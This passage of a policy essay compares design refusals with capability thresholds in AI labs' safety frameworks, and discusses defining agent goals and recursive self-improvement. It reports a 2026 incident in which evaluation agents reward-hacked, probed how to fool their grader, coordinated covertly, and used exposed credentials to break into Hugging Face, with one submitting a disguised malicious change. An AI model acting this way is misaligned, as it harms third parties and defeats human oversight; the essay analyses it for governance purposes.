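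These problems might be worth solving if the rest of the proposal were in place. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories keep to it or what would happen to those that didn't. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

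| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would have to comply | When it would apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing statement | Systems able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance; undue power-seeking | All developers | From development onwards |
| Global Call | Whatever governments agree on | Countries that join, and their developers | Once an agreement exists |
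| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | All developers | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Aguirre | Systems that are autonomous, general and at least as capable as the best people | All developers | In training and use, through computing caps |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | If governments choose to slow development |
| Amodei | Using a much more capable model on its successors for 60 to 90 days; passing thresholds without matching safety | Frontier companies | In training, internal use and release |
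| OpenAI | Passing thresholds, still unset, without sufficient safeguards | Laboratories that adopt the standards | Before each threshold |

### Those who reject limits

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that the industry didn't need a collective slowdown. He pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. This is a fair argument about releases, since a company that sells a dangerous product bears much of the harm, but it is weaker for automated research, where the company benefits from going faster and everyone shares the risk.

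In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that companies might agree to limit the growth of AI's abilities. But they wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*. They cited falling costs and the growing number of developers, and both reasons still apply.

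Governments have been no more encouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump's position shifted a little afterwards. According to Amodei, the voluntary White House accord of late September advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

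Other critics object to who would control the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, told his followers that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also argued that regulating frontier laboratories lets incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection, but the exemption wouldn't protect a start-up that later reached the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies instead. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason he objects to letting the head of a company that is winning the race, and was then preparing to sell shares, set the pace.

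Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the American lead over China is large enough to weaken the argument about authoritarian states, and that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei's main obstacle is getting countries to agree and checking that they comply, or whether he would oppose a pause even under a treaty.

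## How does refusing to build something differ from stopping at a capability threshold?

Amodei and Altman would both let developers move on to more capable systems once their safeguards were good enough. Many large AI companies already promise something similar in their frontier safety frameworks, where they set capability thresholds and commit to certain steps when a model reaches one. A design refusal, by contrast, applies however good the safeguards are.

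### How the threshold method works

To set a capability threshold, a company names a risk and works out how a model could cause it. For example, AI might speed up AI research so much that new dangers appeared faster than staff could find them. The company then chooses the level of ability at which the risk becomes serious, such as doubling the pace of research. That level must be testable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a risk only if the company can measure the ability behind it.

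Testing usually begins with general measurements. Microsoft benchmarks its most advanced models on reasoning, planning and software engineering during pretraining, after pretraining, after later training and before release. It repeats these benchmarks at least every six months. If a model does well, testers give it extra training, better instructions and more tools to find the most it can do, because a model can look weaker than it is when testers only ask it questions. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

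If the model has reached the level, the company adds safeguards or stops. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at High, and even during development for a model at Critical. The safeguards might be training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, or limiting what the model can reach.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the required safeguards were in place.

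In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Microsoft made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks and define the risks they would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They therefore accepted that some systems should not be built, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. Microsoft published its first framework in February 2025.

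### The thresholds for AI research

The companies have set very different thresholds for AI research and promised very different responses to reaching them. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 after readers said it could be clearer. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, but the September 2025 version had no such number.

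| Framework and level | Threshold for AI research | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Tighten security to its High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
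| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | Pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past, or a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Tighten security, and review safety before large-scale internal use |
| Microsoft, High | A model can do "multiple days' worth of generalist human labor", or the vast majority of coding at expert level | Further review and safeguards |
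| Microsoft, Critical | A model can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" far more cheaply than people could do the work | Further review and safeguards |

Anthropic's threshold comes earlier than OpenAI's Critical level, but Anthropic has to do less when it gets there. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the roadmap as a public list of goals that Anthropic considers "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic must pursue them whatever its competitors do, but pursuing a goal is much weaker than halting. (The same revision made Anthropic's promise to pause conditional, which a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called a massive change.)

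OpenAI would halt, but it might learn too late that it had reached the threshold. Its example of a fivefold speed-up is getting from its o1 model to something like o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could build about three generations of models, equal to about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before it had enough evidence that it had reached the level. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator. The leading indicator, the research-scientist agent, should give an earlier warning, but OpenAI attaches no number to it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should give readers a criterion for it, since current models already outperform people at some narrow tasks.

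The other three capabilities get little attention. OpenAI groups self-replication, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources under "autonomous replication and adaptation", which it studies but has set no threshold for. If the danger grows, it plans to start tracking the category formally. Microsoft added loss of control to its tracked risks in February 2026, but it is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. Neither company has a threshold for systems that set their own goals. OpenAI's rule that a risk must be measurable helps explain the gap. The rule is a serious limitation of thresholds, because a company can refuse to build something before anyone knows how to test for it.

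### Five differences

A company with a capability threshold stops when a test shows that a model has reached it, whereas a company that refuses to build something rules it out based on a description of the project. Suppose a team wants to train an agent that runs its own experiments and retrains itself on the results. A threshold would allow the team to go ahead and test the agent along the way, but under a refusal its manager would turn down the proposal.

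A refusal can apply before any training starts. By the time Microsoft runs its first benchmarks, it has committed chips, money and staff to the model, and stopping is harder. Thresholds can apply somewhat earlier if a company acts on forecasts. OpenAI, for example, promises extra safeguards for models it expects to reach its Critical threshold.

The two approaches also need different evidence. With a threshold, somebody usually has to show that a model has reached the level, so work continues when the evidence is unclear. A plain refusal needs no evidence about the model. Suleyman's promise to Bloomberg falls between the two, because Microsoft would stop work on a system that might run away from people until it could prove the system safe. Work would therefore stop when the evidence is unclear. A company can also choose to apply a threshold this way. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls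 on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, after concluding only that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities.

It is easier to see who can change a threshold than who can change a refusal. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. At Microsoft, the chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework, and the company publishes material ones within 30 days. Suleyman's refusal has no such procedure. His emphasis moved from containment to alignment during 2026, and nobody had to announce or explain the change.

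Finally, the two commitments fail differently. A threshold fails when tests miss an ability or the company moves the level, though outsiders can at least compare the old and new versions. A refusal can fail with its wording unchanged, because the company can decide that its new system isn't the kind it meant, and outsiders may never hear about that decision.

### A model that speeds up research by 1.5 times

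Suppose a developer's newest model lets its researchers progress 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the developer has set its threshold at twice as fast. A year's progress now takes eight months, and at the threshold it would take six.

Based on this model alone, the developer has not reached its threshold and has no new obligations. OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and a careful developer would do that here. It would also check how accurate its estimate was. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1, the developer has to choose whether to act on the middle or the top of the range.

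The answer also depends on which models count. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met its research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. If the developer in the example expects its next model to reach 2.2, it could also determine today that it has met the threshold.

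A doubling of the pace can also be a surprisingly late signal. Suppose AI helps with a share *s* of the research work, makes that share *k* times faster, and leaves the rest as it was. If the pieces of work have to follow one another, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If coding is half of the work and AI makes it three times faster, the speed-up is 1/(1/2 + 1/6), or 1.5. If AI did the coding instantly, the speed-up would be only 2. The developer could therefore hand all of its coding to AI and only just reach the threshold, because the half of the research that people still did would limit the speed-up.

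Whether a refusal rules out a model depends on how the developer defines what it will not build. A refusal to build any system that can improve itself would forbid the 1.5 model, while a refusal limited to systems that build their successors with no human work would allow it. The IDAIS wording, which requires both human approval and human assistance, would also allow it while people still did half of the research, though it is less clear how much assistance would be enough later. Under Suleyman's promise to Bloomberg, the 1.5 figure would hardly matter, because the developer would have to decide whether the system might run away from people and, if so, prove that it was safe.

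A refusal isn't always stricter than a threshold. If the speed-up reached 2.5 while engineers still made a real contribution to each new model, a threshold of 2 would apply, but a refusal that covered only research done without people would not.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that they had reached thresholds that once seemed distant. OpenAI's case concerned hacking, but its Critical levels for hacking and self-improvement carry the same instruction to halt, so this case is the best available guide to how that instruction works.

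At first, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI had reached the Critical level. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, "OpenAI needs to say much more". Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) also reports the view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. This disagreement after a real break-in shows that the threshold's wording was less precise than it looked.

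OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, was keeping its largest planned run on hold, and had left many Astra projects paused until they met a stricter security standard. Projects that already met the standard continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model had reached Critical. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

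This may well have been consistent with the framework, because OpenAI has to halt only until it has specified sufficient safeguards, and it decides what is sufficient. But in practice, the instruction to halt led to some weeks of partial delay. The critique of OpenAI's red line complains that the company never defined the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the High standard "super vague" after the 2025 revision.

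However, the delay was real. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had come at great cost and held up its frontier research. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A refusal is harder to observe, because outsiders rarely hear about projects a company decided not to start.

Critics also worry that companies will rewrite thresholds as they approach them. In 2025, OpenAI said that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when Astra was close to that level. Yet the changes that OpenAI has described since then mostly add requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use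 by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also says that developers should train frontier models without live access to the internet. That is close to a flat prohibition, since it applies whether or not a test has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

A company can also pass a threshold without noticing. Research speed is especially easy to miss because it is a property of the whole company, so no single test of a model will reveal it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic admitted to investors that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately and might not recognise future ones in time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

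Anthropic then did more than its threshold seems to have required. The Straits Times reports that the company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. He stressed that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had also told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering adding protections for human control to its policy. If it adopted a rule against handing model development over to Claude, its threshold policy would contain something very like a design refusal.

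The best argument for refusing to build a system is that refusing doesn't depend on catching a dangerous ability in a test. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, among the problems it is studying. A company that never trains a self-improving agent doesn't need to find out whether the agent is sandbagging.

But a broad refusal also rules out harmless software. An email filter that retrains itself each night on the messages people mark as spam is improving itself without anyone checking the result. Nobody wants to ban it, so the refusal needs an exception. That exception will probably depend on how capable or how general the system is, which the company would then have to measure.

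### Microsoft's two approaches

Microsoft uses both approaches. Suleyman says what the company won't build, the draft Code of Conduct turns some of those refusals into rules for how models behave, and the Frontier Governance Framework sets capability thresholds. Help Net Security reports that the Code is meant to work alongside the framework "where applicable".

The Code applies only to MAI models, while the framework also covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft had retrained that heavily could therefore be subject to the framework's thresholds but not to the Code.

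Suleyman's position differs most clearly from the framework on self-improvement. He told Semafor that humanist superintelligence can't have the capacity to improve itself. The framework requires further review and safeguards for a model that can fully automate AI research, as it does for one that can do several days of office work on its own. Microsoft could therefore release a model that automates AI research after that review, although its head of AI says the company will not build one.

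In its framework, Microsoft also promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, whether before or after release. In practice, that could come close to Suleyman's promise to Bloomberg. But the framework lets Microsoft continue unless it identifies a risk it can't handle, whereas Suleyman's promise would require it to prove safety first. For a system that nobody fully understands, the two rules could easily lead to opposite decisions.

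The framework's release rule also causes a problem for autonomy. Microsoft must reduce a model's risk to low or medium before release, and it re-evaluates the model to confirm that its capabilities are rated at that level. This makes sense for weapons, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents gives a terrorist less help. It's harder to apply to research and coding, where customers are paying for the ability itself. A model rated medium can handle a few hours of software work but needs a person to step in when something complicated goes wrong. Microsoft would have to either sell a less capable agent or argue that monitoring and limited access had reduced the risk without reducing the ability. The framework's wording can be read as requiring the first or allowing the second.

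The Code goes further than the framework on loss of control, because it at least contains rules on accepting shutdown. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists updating the framework to address loss of control among the year's achievements, but the update set no threshold.

If an MAI model obeyed every rule in the Code and could also do all of Microsoft's AI research cheaply, the Code would allow it as long as people assigned the work. The framework would require Microsoft to review the model and add safeguards. Under the refusal Suleyman described to Semafor, Microsoft should never have built the model. If the model existed anyway, the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, would make the final decision on releasing it.

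## Can "setting its own goals" be defined well enough to forbid?

Goal-setting is the only one of the four capabilities that both Suleyman and Microsoft AI's draft Code rule out by name. Taken literally, a ban on systems that can set their own goals would rule out every AI agent, because agents set goals whenever they plan. According to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a common feature of recent agents is that they break a given goal into subtasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention. An agent asked to help write a great conference paper might decide to look up highly cited papers, gather information on the topic and draft an outline, though the user didn't specifically request any of these steps.

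### Four kinds of goal

Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on cloud computing, and a manager tells an agent to "cut our cloud bill by 20%".

The manager has set the final goal, which is a bill of $40,000 or less.

The agent then chooses sub-goals that would meet its goal. It might switch off idle test servers to save $6,000, move old files to cheaper storage to save $2,500, and sign a one-year contract to get a $1,500 discount.

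The agent also has to interpret any unclear parts of the instruction. "Our cloud bill" could mean everything the company spends on cloud computing, or only the invoice from its main supplier. An agent that chose the second reading could move a fifth of the work to another supplier and report success, even though the company's total spending hadn't changed.

Finally, the agent could pursue a goal that serves none of its instructions. After cutting the bill, it might use a spare server to run calculations for another company's agent that had asked for help.

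Most people would say that only the agent running someone else's calculations had set its own goal. But a ban limited to such cases would miss much of what worries Suleyman, since Omohundro's chess robot gathers money and copies itself as sub-goals of winning at chess. Similarly, if the cloud agent stole an administrator's password to switch off a server without permission, it would still be doing what the manager asked. Banning sub-goals, however, would rule out planning. Reinterpreting instructions is no easier to forbid, because every instruction leaves something out and a good assistant fills the gaps.

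The kinds also overlap. Signing the contract is a sensible sub-goal if the manager only cares about the monthly bill, but a misreading if the manager planned to leave that supplier in the spring. The agent's records wouldn't show which it was, so two auditors could study the same log and disagree.

### Scales of autonomy

Some researchers measure how much an agent does without people, so they don't have to classify its goals. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea work. It also cites the levels of driving automation, which show that regulation can be based on a scale.

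*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts scales for AI agents by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role towards the user, or the role left for the user. An agent could rank high on one scale and low on another, so auditors would first have to agree on which scale to use.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user directs every action.
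2. As a collaborator, the user plans and acts together with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when a specified risky situation needs a go-ahead.
5. As an observer, the user can only watch.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, and suggest certificates stating the level. This would suit a corporate pledge quite well, since a company could promise never to sell an agent at level 5, and two auditors could usually agree on the level by checking when the product stops to ask the user. Agreeing would be harder if customers could turn these requests off. The auditors would also have to decide whether an AI system can be the approver, since Feng and colleagues allow the user to be "human or AI".

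But the level describes how the agent is supervised and reveals little about its goals. A level 5 cloud agent that only switched off idle servers would not be setting its own goals in any worrying sense. A level 3 agent could consult the manager all day and still run the other company's calculations between questions.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and her three co-authors worked at Hugging Face when they published their paper, 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into the company. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, because mistakes compound and a system free to write and run any code could override the people in charge. They accept that some benefits grow too, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance. They therefore want developers to keep building "semi-autonomous" agents but not fully autonomous ones, which they define as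 systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints".

Their scale has five levels, each tied to a piece of code. At the first, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and the tool's inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Auditors who could read the program would probably agree on its level.

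However, the scale leaves out the definition's phrase "beyond predefined constraints". Under the scale, any coding assistant that writes and runs programs is fully autonomous and companies should not have built it, whereas under the definition that depends on the limits around the assistant. *Defining AI Agents*, meanwhile, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. If careful readers can't agree on whether the forbidden systems exist, a pledge not to build them needs more exact wording.

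The most useful part of the definition is the phrase about constraints, which doesn't mention goals. An auditor would ask whether the system stayed inside limits that people had set beforehand. Microsoft's test is very similar.

### Staying within authorised scope

Under the draft Code, the limit is whatever a person has authorised. For example, the manager might write down that the cloud agent may stop or change test servers and move files more than a year old, but may not sign contracts.

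| The agent's action | Kind of goal | Mitchell and colleagues' limit | Authorised scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches off idle test servers | Sub-goal | Allowed | Allowed |
| Signs a one-year contract for a discount | Sub-goal | Allowed, if it needs no new code | Forbidden |
| Moves work to a second supplier | Reinterpretation | Depends on the technical limits | Forbidden, because it needs a new contract |
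| Runs another company's calculations on a test server | Serves no instruction | Depends on whether running new code there is allowed | Forbidden, because nobody authorised the task |

Two auditors with the manager's note would probably agree on all four. Without it, they would again have to guess what the manager wanted. The test therefore depends on how clear the authorisation is, and a customer in a hurry will often write only "cut our cloud bill by 20%". Writing a detailed note also takes time, which is a drawback for a product sold to save time.

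The agent is allowed to change test servers, so a program that checked only its access would find nothing wrong with the calculations. An auditor has to recognise that they have nothing to do with the bill, which is a judgement about purpose. Checking scope still requires some judgement about purpose, but comparing an action with a written task is much easier than working out what the agent wants.

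A company could test its wording before relying on it by giving two auditors the same 100 logged actions and asking each to mark the violations. If each marked ten but only five were the same, they would agree on 90 of the 100 actions, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked. The second figure is the important one for a red line, because most of what any agent does is obviously harmless.

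### What happened at Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the records on its premises. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

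Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal software service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

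Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, submitting a flag computed this way would have earned full marks, because OpenAI wasn't checking how agents got them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to review their records and disqualify them, so they tried to find out how the grader worked and how to fool it.

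Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold useful information. They got into its systems using login details that people had accidentally left exposed online, and reached internal data and private code. About 700 agents took part, nearly all running on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. During the days the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the grader.

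Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

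### New goals, or the given goal by forbidden means?

OpenAI has described the agents in the incident both as pursuing their assigned goal and as departing from it. In its technical report, OpenAI calls their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", which suggests they used forbidden means to reach the assigned goal. But in the same report it says messages from other agents caused models "to deviate from their goal", and in the accompanying post it calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

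Most of the evidence favours the first description. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, but the totals are so lopsided that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall pattern. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

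Even so, the agents weren't pursuing quite the goal OpenAI had given them. OpenAI was testing whether they could exploit a particular flaw, but they were working towards a passing score. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. It is a kind of reinterpretation, but the instruction was too clear for misunderstanding to be an excuse. OpenAI found that training had encouraged such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received its reward.

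Some of what the agents did served no goal that a person had given them. The classification found that 21 of the 100 acted partly to help other agents. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results, and one noted in its reasoning that the task didn't tell agents to help each other. Some of this may have a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and agents that expected disqualification had little left to lose. They may also have treated other agents' requests as instructions, in which case the goal came from another agent rather than from themselves or a person.

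Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). This is only weak evidence of a new goal, because the agents believed that the answers alone would get them disqualified.

A ban on "setting its own goals" would therefore have left room for a long argument about the most serious incident of its kind so far. The other definitions do better, though not equally well:

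- On Feng and colleagues' scale, agents that nobody supervises step by step are at or near level 5. The agents that honestly attempted their tasks would be at the same level as the 700 attackers, because the supervision was the same.
- Under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, the attackers were fully autonomous once they were running code outside their limits. A week earlier, an auditor would have seen agents in a closed environment and called them semi-autonomous. The answer changed because of a software flaw that nobody had noticed.
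- By the test of authorised scope, the attack was a violation, and the agents themselves often said so.

The one problem with scope was who could give permission. Agents on the message board proposed plans, asked for consent and vetoed each other's ideas, and some treated the board's approval as sufficient. One agent used stolen login details to submit a disguised change to Hugging Face's private code. Two of the AI systems helping the investigators reviewed this. The first did not say clearly that the change was malicious, and the second thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the plan. Wijk and colleagues considered the act plainly malicious and deceptive. A rule on scope should therefore name the people who can widen the scope, and rule out permission from other agents unless one of those people has delegated that power.

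### Whether goals can be observed

Any rule about an AI's goals faces the objection that nobody can look inside a model and see what it wants, and that it may not want anything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, and that AI systems aren't known to have such mental states.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard this is in practice. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records that included the models' raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely get to see. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and found a list of overlapping motives, which they presented with several caveats. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the grader. The investigators also relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack to read most of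 the material.

A rule can cover behaviour and permissions without settling what goals a model has. Similarly, a court can find that someone entered a building without permission before it knows why. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do separately from what an organisation lets it do. The capability rating informs the permission rating but doesn't determine it, so a company could give a very capable agent only junior-level permissions.

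OpenAI's experiments after the attack give this reply some support. It tested a system in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions, and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents run on, the tendency to attack outside systems fell, in some tests by a factor of more than 100. These are early results from a company checking its own systems on an incident it already understood. But they suggest that a reviewer can recognise a breach of permission without a theory of the model's goals, and that the same model can behave very differently in another setting.

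Motives still matter for predicting what a model will do next. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish the underlying "motives" and how training produced them. This is sensible because a developer that only blocks the last forbidden action may be surprised by a different one. Rules on scope would also miss an unwanted goal that a model might pursue within its permissions, as the cloud agent would if it kept choosing slightly worse deals from a supplier it favoured for no good reason.

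A rule on scope also doesn't limit how much a person may authorise. If a company's owner tells an agent to "grow the business however you see fit", almost any goal the agent chooses is within scope, and it can keep choosing new ones for years. To forbid that, Microsoft would have to restrict the authorisations themselves, perhaps by requiring each to name a task, a budget and an end date. The draft Code comes close to requiring an end date, because a model must stop when its authorisation expires, but none of its reported clauses would prevent such a broad instruction.

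## When does AI-assisted research become recursive self-improvement?

An agent can help build a more capable successor while staying within its authorised scope, because someone at the laboratory may have asked it to. Rules on goals and permissions therefore do little to limit self-improvement. A limit has to cap either how much of the research AI may do or how much improvements in AI may contribute to further improvements. The two are easy to confuse, and most arguments about whether recursive self-improvement has begun depend on which one the speaker means.

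### From suggested code to a successor built without people

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a scale from 0 to 5 for how automated a research task is. The levels are roughly as follows, and the examples are all about making the next model cheaper to train.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, not used | Nothing | A researcher works alone |
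| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience | A chatbot explains a term |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task | The AI suggests code, and the researcher checks all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction | The AI writes and runs each experiment the researcher chooses |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Asked for a cheaper method, the AI plans and runs the experiments, and the researcher approves the result |
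| 5, autonomous | Everything, with little or no human involvement | The AI notices that training costs too much, finds a cheaper method, tests it and puts it into use |

Epoch AI applied this scale to more than sixty tasks at a leading laboratory, such as watching a training run for faults. A laboratory can be at level 4 for some tasks and level 1 for others. For AI to design and train its successor with no human step, every necessary task would have to be at level 5. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and acknowledges that future systems might improve by routes that don't resemble human research, which its task list would not cover.

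People draw the line for recursive self-improvement almost anywhere on this scale. Two economists who surveyed the definitions for METR (2026) found that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, count any case in which a model's abilities help produce better models, which would include level 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor "fully autonomously". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark's description of a Claude "built by the version before it, without human involvement". The IDAIS scientists would stop earlier, since they want humans to assist as well as approve.

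The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. No level on Epoch AI's scale corresponds to that, because the scale measures who does the work rather than what the work achieves.

### Improvement with no single self-improver

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI technology as a whole would improve recursively without any agent editing itself. He expected developers to automate the tasks that make up AI research with many separate AI services, each of which might help build better versions of the others. The word "self" suggests one program rewriting its own code, which he considered a misleading picture. He thought self-modifying agents had no natural role in this process and would be of little use by the time developers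 could easily build them.

Anthropic's research in 2026 fits much of this description. Thousands of agents write code, run experiments and review one another's changes, and their work goes into a new model. Drexler's services were more specialised, whereas one general family of models now fills most of the roles. But he was right that a research department can improve its AI recursively even when no single system in it improves itself. A literal ban on systems that can improve themselves might not apply to such a department, and neither would the ban experts discussed in London on models that update their own weights.

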